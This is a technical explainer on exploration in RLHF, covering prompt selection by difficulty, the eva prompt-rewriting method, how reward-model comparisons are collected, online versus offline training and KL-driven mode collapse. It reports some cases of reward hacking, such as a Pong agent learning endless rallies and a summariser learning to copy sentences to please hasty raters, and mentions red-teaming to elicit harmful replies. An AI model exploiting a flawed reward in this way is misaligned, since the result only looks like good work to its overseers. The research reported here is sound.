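A reward model rarely gives eight bear stories exactly the same score, so zero advantages are mainly a problem for pass-or-fail rewards. But near-ties can also cause problems. If seven stories score 1.50 and one scores 1.51, dividing by the standard deviation again gives 2.65 for the one story and −0.38 for each of the others, as if it had been right and they had been wrong, even though the 0.01 difference may well be noise in the reward model.

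If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that eight answers include both a success and a failure is $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$. This is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, 57% when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and 8% when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99.

A policy learns little from a problem it always solves. Constant failure is harder to interpret. *LongZero* (2026), which trains models on questions they write themselves, found that questions the model consistently failed were often defective, for example because two source documents contradicted each other. But if a policy solves a sound problem once in 1,000 attempts, it will also fail eight times in a row 99% of the time. Exploration would be most valuable on such a problem, but a filter that discards prompts after eight failures will almost always discard it.

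### Selecting prompts by difficulty

The simplest remedy is to generate answers first and throw away the groups with identical scores. DAPO, a 2025 method, generates answers for about three times as many prompts as each batch needs. *Olmo 3* keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full of usable groups, and reports that this made training considerably more stable.

*Buffer Matters* (2026) compared three filters on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With the filter that kept groups in which every answer was wrong, training collapsed after 150 steps. The paper attributes the collapse to the zero-advantage groups, but a zero advantage alone gives a zero update, so something else in the training set-up must have contributed. The paper also suggests that a filter favouring prompts with accuracy near 0.5 removed slightly easier and harder prompts that were still useful.

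Developers can avoid some of the wasted generation by testing prompts before training starts. For its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo's team sampled eight answers per prompt and removed prompts with a pass rate above 62.5%. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) dropped maths questions that its starting model answered correctly in all eight attempts, along with questions whose answers were short on average. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) sampled five answers per prompt and kept prompts with pass rates above zero and up to 80%, or up to 40% where the developers wanted harder instructions. Five answers give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. If a model solves a prompt 10% of the time, it has a 59% chance of failing all five attempts, so Motif's filter would discard more than half of such prompts.

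A test done before training also goes out of date as the policy improves. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) instead predicts each prompt's success rate during training, before the policy generates any answers, and keeps prompts with intermediate predictions. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) picks the prompts whose estimated accuracy is closest to 0.5. A pass-or-fail reward with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when $p$ is 0.1. *DARE* (2026) samples prompts with weights from a bell-shaped curve centred on 0.5, so it still sometimes picks harder and easier prompts.

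These rules depend on good predictions. One estimator that *DARE* uses for comparison has the policy answer a random reference set at every step, then predicts the policy's success on other prompts from their similarity to that set. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) also predicts across prompts. Throughout training, its batches contained more informative prompts than those chosen by uniform sampling or by MoPPS, which tracks each prompt separately. With a large training set, prompts rarely recurred often enough for MoPPS to predict well.

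The gains in final accuracy look modest. *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) tested its own online selection method on two Qwen2.5 maths models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 37.9% accuracy on three maths tests, against 31.5% with uniform sampling, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.0%, against 46.7%. These are the best scores from each run, which favours noisy runs, and one of the tests has only 40 questions. Removing all-wrong prompts before training had mixed results, raising the smaller model's average from a baseline of 32.6% to 34.1% but lowering the larger model's from 47.5% to 46.5%.

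All of these rules select for difficulty, and none favors a prompt because its subject is new. They still favor a prompt the policy solves half the time, however often training has used it, and give no priority to a prompt on a new subject if the policy already answers it correctly every time. Selecting for difficulty does provide information in a narrow sense, because a group of both correct and incorrect answers lets training distinguish those the checker accepts from those it rejects.

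### Creating new prompts with eva

Selection is limited to existing prompts. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) adds a procedure that writes new ones. Its method, eva, alternates between a creator, which produces prompts, and a solver, the policy that learns to answer them.

The creator first measures how informative each existing prompt is. The policy writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the prompt gets the value

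$$\text{info}(x)=\max_i r(x,y_i)-\min_i r(x,y_i).$$

For DPO and other offline methods, a prompt's value is the highest score among its answers minus the lowest. The online version subtracts the mean score instead. The creator samples prompts in proportion to this value. If the bear stories score between 0.5 and 2.0, their prompt has an offline value of 1.5 and is 15 times as likely to be picked as one with a value of 0.1. The creator then has a language model rewrite the sampled prompts into more demanding or more varied ones. The new prompt might ask for the same story told by the seal in under 200 words.

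The value is meant to approximate regret, the gap between the policy's answers and the best possible answer. The best possible answer is unknown, so eva uses the best sampled answer instead. If every bear story the policy writes is equally mediocre, the value is close to zero, even if a much better kind of story exists that the policy almost never writes. eva can therefore find prompts where the policy's answers vary in quality but can miss those where they are all poor.

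Ye and colleagues tested eva on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with 10,000 starting prompts. They first trained the model with DPO, then compared several ways of running a second round. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 challenging prompts.

| Second round of training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51.6% |
| Existing prompts sampled by eva's rule, not rewritten | 55.3% |
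| Rewritten prompts, chosen by variance of the scores | 54.8% |
| Rewritten prompts, chosen uniformly | 57.5% |
| Rewritten prompts, chosen by eva's rule | 60.1% |
| New prompts, mostly written by people | 59.8% |

Of eva's 8.5-point gain, 5.9 points come from a second round with prompts that were chosen uniformly and rewritten, and its selection rule adds the other 2.6. Choosing prompts by variance did worse than choosing them uniformly, even though difficulty filters for pass-or-fail problems favour high-variance prompts. A rule that works with an answer checker may therefore not carry over to a learned reward model.

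eva's lead over new human prompts is 0.3 points, equivalent to one or two of the 500 benchmark prompts, so the two are best regarded as equal on this test. That is still a useful result, because eva needed no additional prompts from people. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, eva barely improved on the first round, with 55.35% against 55.01%, and new human prompts reached 55.74%. With an online algorithm called RLOO, eva raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 52.6% to 62.4%, about as much as training on six times as many human prompts.

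eva selects for room to improve, as the reward model measures it. The rewriting step does produce prompts that nobody had written, but the rule doesn't reward them for being unusual. Over several rounds, the prompts moved towards maths and coding.

*LongZero* goes further and has the model write its own questions. The model answers each one several times with the source documents in view, and keeps the question only if at least one answer is right and at least one is wrong. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept 13.1% of its questions, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model kept 17.7%. Like the filters, this rule selects questions by difficulty, but the difficulty adjusts to the model because the same model writes and tests the questions.

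Neither method asks people to judge answers to the new prompts. LongZero doesn't need them to because a matching rule checks the answers. eva uses a reward model that stays fixed while the prompts change. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the new prompts can fall outside the reward model's training data, so the reward model would need further training as well.

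## Reward-model data, collected before or between training runs

The reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons in $D$, so how developers choose those comparisons matters. The researchers who popularised RLHF in 2017 asked people to compare pairs on which their reward predictors disagreed. The teams that later applied the method to language models mostly showed raters ordinary samples from the models they had, and drew new samples as the models improved.

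### One comparison, step by step

Take two of the bear stories from earlier. The developer draws the prompt, a model writes both stories, a contractor prefers one, and the triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ joins $D$. Training then adjusts the two scores. If $\Delta$ is the preferred story's score minus the other's, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta)\big] = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big),$$

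so training always raises $\Delta$. With the earlier scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the first story has a 73% chance of winning. A contractor who prefers the first pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.27. A contractor who prefers the second pushes them the other way with a force of 0.73. Weighted by the reward model's own odds, the two pushes cancel exactly (0.73 × 0.27 − 0.27 × 0.73 = 0), and the same is true of every other pair. Before the label arrives, the loss provides no reason to ask about this pair instead of another.

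The loss also doesn't separate label noise from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the reward model gives even odds on two pairs. Contractors have judged hundreds of pairs like the first and split evenly, but nobody has judged any like the second. Each pair adds 0.69 to the loss whichever way the label falls, and a single score per answer can't distinguish the two cases. Yet one more label on the first pair would barely improve the reward model, while a label on the second might improve it a lot.

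### Offline, periodic and online collection

In offline collection, people label only the supervised model's answers, and the developer then trains the policy against a frozen reward model. The only bear stories in the reward model's training data are ones the supervised model wrote. If the policy drifts towards longer or sadder stories, the reward model has to extrapolate, and no later labels will correct its mistakes.

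With periodic collection, labelers judge the trained policy's answers after each run, which gives the reward model direct evidence about that policy. The next run changes the policy's answers again, and nobody judges the new ones until the run ends, so the evidence is always about one round old.

In online collection, labels arrive during the run. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built a system of this kind at OpenAI for the language model GPT-2. The policy wrote $N_\pi$ = 2 million answers in a run, and before the $n$-th answer the system needed

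$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

labels, where $N_0$ is the number collected before the run and $N$ the number at the end. Halfway through the run, three quarters of the additional labels had to be in. Training paused whenever the raters fell behind. The team retrained the reward model 19 times along the way, or about once per 100,000 answers on average, so its evidence was never far out of date.

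A developer could even update after every label. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes this sequential approach from the one it studies, which collects labels in large batches. It prefers large batches because updating a language model takes a lot of compute. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, add a hybrid setting, where the developer starts with an existing dataset and keeps adding new labels. The literature uses these terms loosely. Some of the work below calls periodic collection "offline", some calls it "online", and one well-known comparison uses "online" for training that involves no new human labels.

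### The 2017 method asked where its predictors disagreed

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari agents on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They fitted three reward predictors, each on a different random resample of the comparisons so far. To choose the next pairs to show people, they drew about ten times as many candidates as they needed, had each predictor predict which clip people would prefer, and kept the pairs with the highest variance among the predictions.

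The variance across predictors roughly distinguishes two cases in which the average prediction is 50%. If the three predictors give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the variance is 0.107, but if all three give it a 50% chance, the variance is zero. Predictors trained on different resamples tend to agree where labels are plentiful and differ where they are scarce, so the variance is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

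To test the rule, Christiano and colleagues replaced it with random selection and kept the rest of the method the same. They did five runs per robot task with 700 labels each, and three runs per Atari game with 5,500 labels each. A program supplied the labels by always preferring the clip with the higher true reward. They call the rule a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse in some tasks. They write that one would ideally rank questions by their expected value of information, meaning how much the answer is likely to improve later decisions, but they left that to future work. Because the program's labels contained no mistakes, the experiment doesn't show how well the rule works when raters contradict one another.

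In a second test in the same paper, the team asked all its questions at the start of training, and the agents did badly. The reward predictor had captured only part of the true reward, and the agents maximised that part. On Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to be interleaved with training. Their evidence for asking again as the policy changes is much stronger than their evidence for picking questions by disagreement.

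Labels were also cheap. Raters took three to five seconds per question, so 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for the same Atari run cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues said that further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns, which makes sense at under a cent per label. Comparing two long chatbot answers takes much longer than five seconds, so this argument doesn't apply to language models.

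Even this method chose only which clips to ask about. The candidate clips came from the agent's ordinary behaviour, and the agent's reward included no bonus for reaching states where the predictors disagreed. The agents did get a small entropy bonus, which encourages undirected exploration, and the team raised it on the robot tasks because the reward kept changing.

### What the first language-model projects did instead

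Ziegler and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the 2017 method or would work on InstructGPT, dropped the disagreement rule. They drew a text at random, sampled four continuations or summaries from the current policy without filtering them, and asked a rater to pick the best. Offering four options saved reading time because the rater could compare more answers for each text.

They also compared online collection with an offline version in which raters saw only the original model's answers:

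| Task | Labels per model | How often raters preferred the online model |
|---|---|---|
| Happy story continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive story continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit summaries, which doesn't match its results. With either figure, fresh labels seem to have helped with summaries and made no difference to style. The numbers are unreliable, though, because in the same series of tests a Reddit model with 60,000 labels beat one with 30,000 only 40% of the time. This suggests that luck in a single training run can affect the result as much as the choice of collection method. Repeating the runs with human raters was expensive.

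Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the benefits of fully online collection did not justify the difficulty. The software had to interleave three processes, a bug in any of them stopped all three, and errors were hard to isolate. Worst, by the time they identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have trained on that rater's labels. Raters who wanted to work quickly could check whether a summary copied the source, since copied sentences are usually true, and the policy learned to copy. Its summaries copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. The team did not notice or penalise this in time. Choosing questions more cleverly would not obviously have helped, because raters could have used the same shortcut on those too.

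They proposed batches as the middle ground and mentioned active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies which examples to label. Since human labels serve only to train the reward model, they pointed out, any existing method for choosing a batch of examples could be used to choose from the policy's samples. They cited methods based on entropy and on gradients but didn't use any. None of their complaints about online collection applies to active selection itself.

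The next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), used batches without active learning. The researchers alternated between sending large batches to raters and retraining on all the labels collected so far. They call this the offline setting, but it is periodic collection as defined above. They "didn't have a systematic plan for which policies to sample from" when choosing answers to show raters, and did what seemed best at the time.

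Their appendix lists where each pair came from. The entries for the final reward model add up to about 64,700 comparisons. Around 44% of these included the Reddit user's own summary, while only about 23% included a summary from a policy trained with PPO, the kind of policy the reward model would have to score. The comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected for InstructGPT had a similar imbalance.

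Stiennon and colleagues' data collection was not entirely passive. For some pairs, their models wrote up to 512 summaries of the same post, and raters saw the one that a reward model scored highest. This is likely to reveal errors that inflate a summary's score, because overrated summaries are more likely to be shown to raters. But the method selects for high scores without accounting for uncertainty.

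The team also collected labels for comparisons whose results they already roughly knew. Most batches compared the supervised model's summaries with the human-written ones, to check whether raters' standards were shifting over time. An active learner that chose pairs only to improve the reward model would skip these as uninformative, and so could not detect such a shift.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

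*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes collecting new data routinely rather than occasionally. At Anthropic, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The first of three portions of data came from the company's initial models, and the second used replies that early reward models had picked from several candidates. For the third, Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies roughly every week and had the crowdworkers talk to the new policies. The paper calls this "online" training, although the updates were periodic rather than continuous.

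Anthropic's weekly updates were meant to produce comparisons between better answers. A reward model that has mostly seen mediocre replies has little basis for ranking excellent ones. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls this miscalibration at high rewards. Anthropic reported that the updates filled out the upper end of the quality range. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, and a controlled experiment that held the amount of data fixed supported the same conclusion. Bai and colleagues also used several snapshots of the model at once, which exposes raters to more varied replies than a single policy would produce.

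In one part of this work, crowdworkers did explore in the full sense. To collect harmlessness data, Anthropic invited them to attack the model, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery. They picked the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that one, so each exchange led further into bad behaviour. The team chose this method to explore such behaviour thoroughly, although they suspected that the data were not ideal for teaching good behaviour. A good red-teamer, like Go-Explore in Montezuma's Revenge, returns to a promising place and explores from there, but nothing in the training algorithm did this.

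Meta followed a similar routine. According to *Llama 2* (2023), raters chose between two model outputs with a focus on helpfulness and safety, and as comparisons accumulated, better reward models let Meta train successively better versions of its chat model. Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* reports that both companies usually worked in cycles of about a week, and that Meta started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept using them throughout. Meta's new labels were therefore added to a large set of older ones about other models' answers.

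The 2017 method included active querying, which means choosing pairs for raters to compare because the reward predictors disagree on them. The pipeline that later work took as standard does not include it, but two related practices survived. Developers kept collecting new labels as the policy changed, a part of the 2017 method that had better evidence behind it than active querying, and they sometimes showed raters the answers that an existing reward model scored highest.

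### Why a fresh round is still passive

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* describes a procedure in which each round starts by updating the policies on the data so far. It then draws a prompt at random, samples one answer from each of two policies, and asks raters which is better, repeating these steps until the batch is full. The raters' choices affect the next batch only through the policies, which the standard pipeline trains to produce answers with high predicted reward.

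New labels are more likely to correct a reward model that overrates a kind of response than one that underrates it, because the policy produces overrated responses more often. Suppose the reference model gives 1% of its bear stories a sad ending, people like these stories exactly as much as the others, and the reward model gives all the other stories the same score. If the reward model overrates sad endings by one point, the exact solution to the RLHF objective with $\beta = 0.5$ raises them to about 7% of the policy's stories. Raters then see about 70 in a batch of 1,000, and their labels bring the score back down. If the reward model instead underrates sad endings by one point, they fall to about 0.14%, and the same batch contains only one or two, which leaves little evidence to correct the error.

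Fresh rounds therefore tend to catch answers the reward model scores too high but miss those it scores too low, the same problem the greedy gambler has. A KL penalty keeps rare answers from disappearing, so with enough rounds and labels those low scores may also be corrected, though this takes much longer.

Developers can add variety with small changes to this process, by sampling at a higher temperature or taking the two answers from different versions of the model. Raters then see more unusual stories, but the extra variety is random, so some of it falls within kinds of story that raters have already judged many times.

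Xiong and colleagues name the lack of strategic exploration as a main weakness of PPO and DPO on fixed data. They point out that, to reach the best policy, such methods need a dataset covering the whole space of prompts and answers, which is infeasible because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to running RLHF in rounds, describes continuous collection as a way to explore that space strategically and to keep the reward model from having to score unfamiliar answers. Even plain sampling provides the second benefit, but strategic exploration requires a rule for deciding what to sample, and collecting data in rounds doesn't supply one.

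### Does online training beat offline training?

By 2024 many developers had switched to DPO on fixed datasets because it was simpler and cheaper, which raised the question of whether they were losing anything. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, compared training on a fixed dataset (offline) with training on new responses from the policy (online). An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled four public datasets in place of human raters. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those labels. The online method first trained a second preference model, also of 770 million parameters, on the same labels. The policy then wrote new pairs of responses, and the second model judged them. Both methods used the same loss function. The 11-billion-parameter model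 then judged the trained policies on 2,048 prompts.

The online policies won more often at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and their best scores were higher on all four datasets. The lead was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. The offline method did worse even though its training settings were tuned by a search, while the online method used one fixed set.

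This is "online" in the sense that the policy generates new text. Neither method received preference labels beyond the original ones, since the judge in the online loop was trained only on the same fixed data. Tang and colleagues stress this because it makes the result surprising. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an online agent gets true rewards for what it tries, so it is expected to do better.

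To test whether the online method does better because it trains on a wider range of answers, the team saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the result. This policy had the same pairs and labels as the online policy in a different order, but on three of the datasets it did little better than before. On the fourth, a collection of chatbot comparisons, it came much closer to the online policy's performance. Shuffling hurt performance only when it was extensive, which suggests that pairs are most useful when they resemble what the policy is currently generating.

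Another test trained the offline method on pairs of answers written by the finished online policy and labeled by the 11-billion-parameter model. Although the answers were excellent and the labels were the best available, the offline policy barely improved on its starting point. Data close to the starting model's own answers did help. Presumably a policy learns little from comparing two answers it would almost never write.

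These results are good evidence for training on the policy's own current output, which passive sampling already provides. They also suggest that novel, high-quality answers may not help merely by being in the dataset. The experiments included no new human judgements, so they don't measure their value. The models were small and already dated in 2024, and Tang and colleagues caution that their conclusions might change with stronger ones.

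*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) is a later test that does include new judgements. It found an advantage in shorter labelling periods, which agrees with the 2017 ablation and the 2019 summary results, and it used much newer models. But all three comparisons concern how often labellers are asked for judgements, and changing that is a different intervention from changing what they are asked about.

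### Preference data in 2026

Little has been published about current practice. In his book, Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them, and that the largest recent public sets are those in Nvidia's HelpSteer series. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what balance of human and AI judgements their latest models use. It is quite possible that some of these companies choose comparisons by uncertainty and have not said so.

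Lambert describes a purchasing process in which a developer signs a contract with a data vendor, agrees on detailed instructions, and receives labels in weekly batches. His example runs for six weeks and costs about $500,000. Buyers expect to discard much of the early data while the instructions are still changing, and hope to see the model improve by week four or five. Vendors book their workforces weeks or months in advance, so a team whose new model isn't ready can't simply postpone, and ends up paying for comparisons between answers from a model it has little confidence in.

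The advice to collect labels on the policy's own answers remains, but in a looser form. In reinforcement learning, on-policy data come from the exact version of the policy that is about to change. Lambert explains that preference data count as on-policy if they come from the same family of models, such as the supervised checkpoint before the RLHF stage.

Many teams avoid the expense by using AI judges, as the Olmo 3 developers did for chat answers, or ready-made reward models. Some domains need no judge, because a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, or an answer to a prompt that includes a constraint with an answer to the same prompt without it. People still do the exploring when they write prompts and work on tasks at the edge of what models can do, which is where much of the remaining human effort now goes, according to Lambert.

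Live products also supply preference data. ChatGPT has shown users two answers and asked which they prefer, and many applications have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Midjourney generates several images for each request and trains on the user's choice. Lambert says chatbot feedback may train the next model or only help evaluate the current one, depending on the application. Users write their own prompts, so this feedback covers requests that no contractor would have invented, but the answers they compare are still ones the developer's models already produce.

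Developers could still choose which pairs to label under any of these arrangements. If a vendor delivers once a week, they have time to generate ten candidate pairs for every one they send out, as the 2017 team did, and at these prices the extra computing would be a small part of the total cost. Selection is even easier with AI judges, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a protocol that picks the prompts on which several judges disagree most.

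## Policy outputs, new text without new human judgements

The policy tries out responses only in the third stage of standard RLHF, so any exploration should happen there.

### One policy update

Suppose one batch contains two new bear stories. The reward model gives the first 1.5 and the second 0.5. The policy is now ten times as likely as the reference model to write the first story, so with β = 0.05 the KL penalty subtracts 0.12 and leaves 1.38. The second story is equally likely under both models, so its reward stays at 0.5.

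PPO compares these totals with a forecast, which usually comes from an extra output on the policy's network. If the forecast for this prompt is 1.0, the first story did 0.38 better than expected and the second did 0.5 worse. The update raises the probability of the first story and lowers that of the second, roughly in proportion to these differences. PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. The updated policy generates the next batch.

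A story missing from the batch has no term of its own in the update, but its probability can still change because one network produces all the stories. If the first story ended sadly, other sad stories may also become more likely. In this way, a policy can gradually reach text it would hardly ever have written at the start, provided each step scores a little better than the one before.

### A frozen reward model adds no human judgement

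With a frozen reward model, new stories and their scores add no information about what people like beyond what is already in $D$, and this can be stated exactly. Let $H$ stand for the raters' preferences and $T$ for all the text, scores and updates of the third stage. Taking the starting models as given,

$$I(H;T) \le I(H;D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It holds whether the policy writes a thousand stories or a billion.

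The third stage is still useful because training against the reward model can make much better use of the judgements in $D$, which the starting policy uses poorly. The 2024 Google DeepMind comparison of online and offline training found that fresh samples helped even though neither method received new labels.

There is, however, a limit to how far a fixed set of judgements can take a policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. People compare $M$ pairs, which involve at most $2M$ different answers. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so the best estimate of its quality remains the average. If every answer is a possible reply to the prompt, and $K$ is the KL divergence the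 policy may spend, the average gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2M)\}}.$$

With 3,000 comparisons and no limit on KL divergence, the cap is about 4.2σ. With 300,000 it is about 5.2σ, so a hundred times as many labels raise it by less than a quarter. The cap stops rising once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reaches about 8.7 with the smaller dataset and about 13.3 with the larger one.

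The assumption of independent answers is unrealistic, because a reward model is meant to generalise from the stories people judged to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues therefore also tested the formula on real models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from those labels. True performance closely followed the square root of $\log M$ ($R^2$ of 97 to 99%). Both the theory and the experiment assume that earlier results don't influence which pairs are compared, so they don't show how much active selection would increase the gain from each label.

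### The optimal policy and a one-in-a-million story

The first section gave the exact solution to the RLHF objective without deriving it. The derivation is short, and it also shows what training aims for when it succeeds. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Define a distribution $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

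$$r(y)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Put this into the objective, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is constant. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

Now suppose that only two bear stories are possible. The reference model nearly always writes the ordinary one and writes the better one once in a million attempts. The reward model correctly scores the better story 1 point higher. Under $\pi^*$, the odds of the better story are

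$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{better})}{\pi^*(\text{ordinary})}\approx 10^{-6}\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

At β = 0.05 the exponential is about 485 million, so the odds are 485 to 1. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, so the odds are 1 to 45.

| β | Share of the better story under the optimal policy | Chance that 10,000 samples from the reference model contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 1% |
| 0.072 | 52% | 1% |
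| 0.1 | 2.2% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 1% |

At β = 0.05, the difficulty is finding the better story. The optimal policy would write it almost every time, but training has a 99% chance of not seeing it in the first 10,000 samples. In that case, every sample is the ordinary story, with the same score. Once the forecast matches that score, the updates stop changing anything and the run appears to have converged. It is still far from the optimum, which has an objective value of 0.31, compared with 0 for the reference model.

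At β = 0.1, finding the story would achieve little. A policy that always wrote it would gain 1 point of reward but incur a penalty of 0.1 × 13.8 = 1.38, so it would do worse than a policy that never wrote it. Even with perfect search, the optimal policy writes the better story about once in 45 attempts.

In both cases the trained policy hardly ever writes the better story, but the two failures need different remedies. More samples or a better search method would help at β = 0.05 but make little difference to the final policy at β = 0.1. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 changes which policy is best but doesn't change the 1% chance of finding the story. A developer therefore can't conclude that a policy explored too little just because it lacks some good kind of answer.

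Real policies also have an advantage that this example leaves out, because they can produce many stories between the ordinary one and the better one. Compare reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 8.2 for 10,000 samples. The optimal policy at β = 0.05 has a KL divergence of 13.8. Reinforcement learning can get that far, since each update starts from the policy that the last one produced, but only if the score improves along the way. If it improves only with the complete better story, the intermediate stories don't help. The theorems in the next section quantify the difficulty of finding such rare answers.

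### An objective that favours few answers

The same formula explains why a policy may narrow to a few answers even when training works perfectly. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives every answer a nonzero probability, as long as the reference model does, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same solution. The mathematics in both papers is correct. The conclusions differ because an answer with a nonzero probability, such as one in a billion, can still be too rare for users to see in practice.

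GX-Chen and colleagues identify two causes. Linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so a small β can turn a trivial advantage into near certainty. With β = 0.001 and equal reference probabilities, a story that scores 0.01 higher than another is about 22,000 times as likely under the best policy. Human labels are too noisy for a difference of 0.01 to be meaningful, so the policy may drop a good story because of an accident of reward-model training.

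The second cause follows from the first section's point that the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of two answers with the same reward. Such ties are common when a program marks answers right or wrong. If the reference model gives one of two tied answers 1,000 times the probability of the other, the best policy does too, at every positive β. A small β can therefore make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one only if the rare answer has a higher reward.

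Their remedy, called MARA, changes the rewards. Two answers are equally likely under $\pi^*$ when

$$r(y_1)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)=r(y_2)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2).$$

MARA takes a good answer that the reference model often writes and raises the rewards of rarer good answers until this condition holds. In the 1,000-to-1 case with β = 0.1, the rarer answer needs an extra reward of 0.69. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased variety without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. MARA can adjust rewards only for answers the policy has sampled, so it addresses the objective but not the search problem.

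*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to reward maximisation itself, which a KL penalty opposes but does not remove. Its alternative divides each reward by the probability that the policy currently gives to that outcome, so rare successes count for more. The paper argues that insufficient exploration does not fully explain why policies collapse, and the one-in-a-million example at β = 0.1 is consistent with that.

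Lowering β to make room for better answers may also cause a problem that doesn't appear in the exact solution, because a real network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this for pass-or-fail rewards, where the ideal result is the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. The paper predicts that if no setting of the network's parameters produces that distribution, a small β pushes training towards policies that repeat only a few correct answers. This prediction is qualitative and doesn't specify the β at which the problem would begin for a given model.

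### What an entropy bonus would change

An entropy bonus is the obvious way to counter this narrowing. The published objectives for language-model RLHF generally don't include a separate one, unlike the 2017 method for robots and Atari agents. For example, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula as InstructGPT, with β = 0.05. An implementation may still include an entropy bonus, because PPO software often has a setting for it that a paper may not mention. According to *RLHF Deciphered*, researchers have tried entropy terms to make the output of RLHF models more varied, with mixed success.

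Suppose a developer adds a bonus of $\alpha H(\pi)$ to the objective. Repeating the derivation gives a new best policy,

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\;e^{r(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

The bonus weakens both the reference model's preferences and the reward's influence. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the better bear story rises from 2.2% to about 7% of the policy's output, an apparent improvement.

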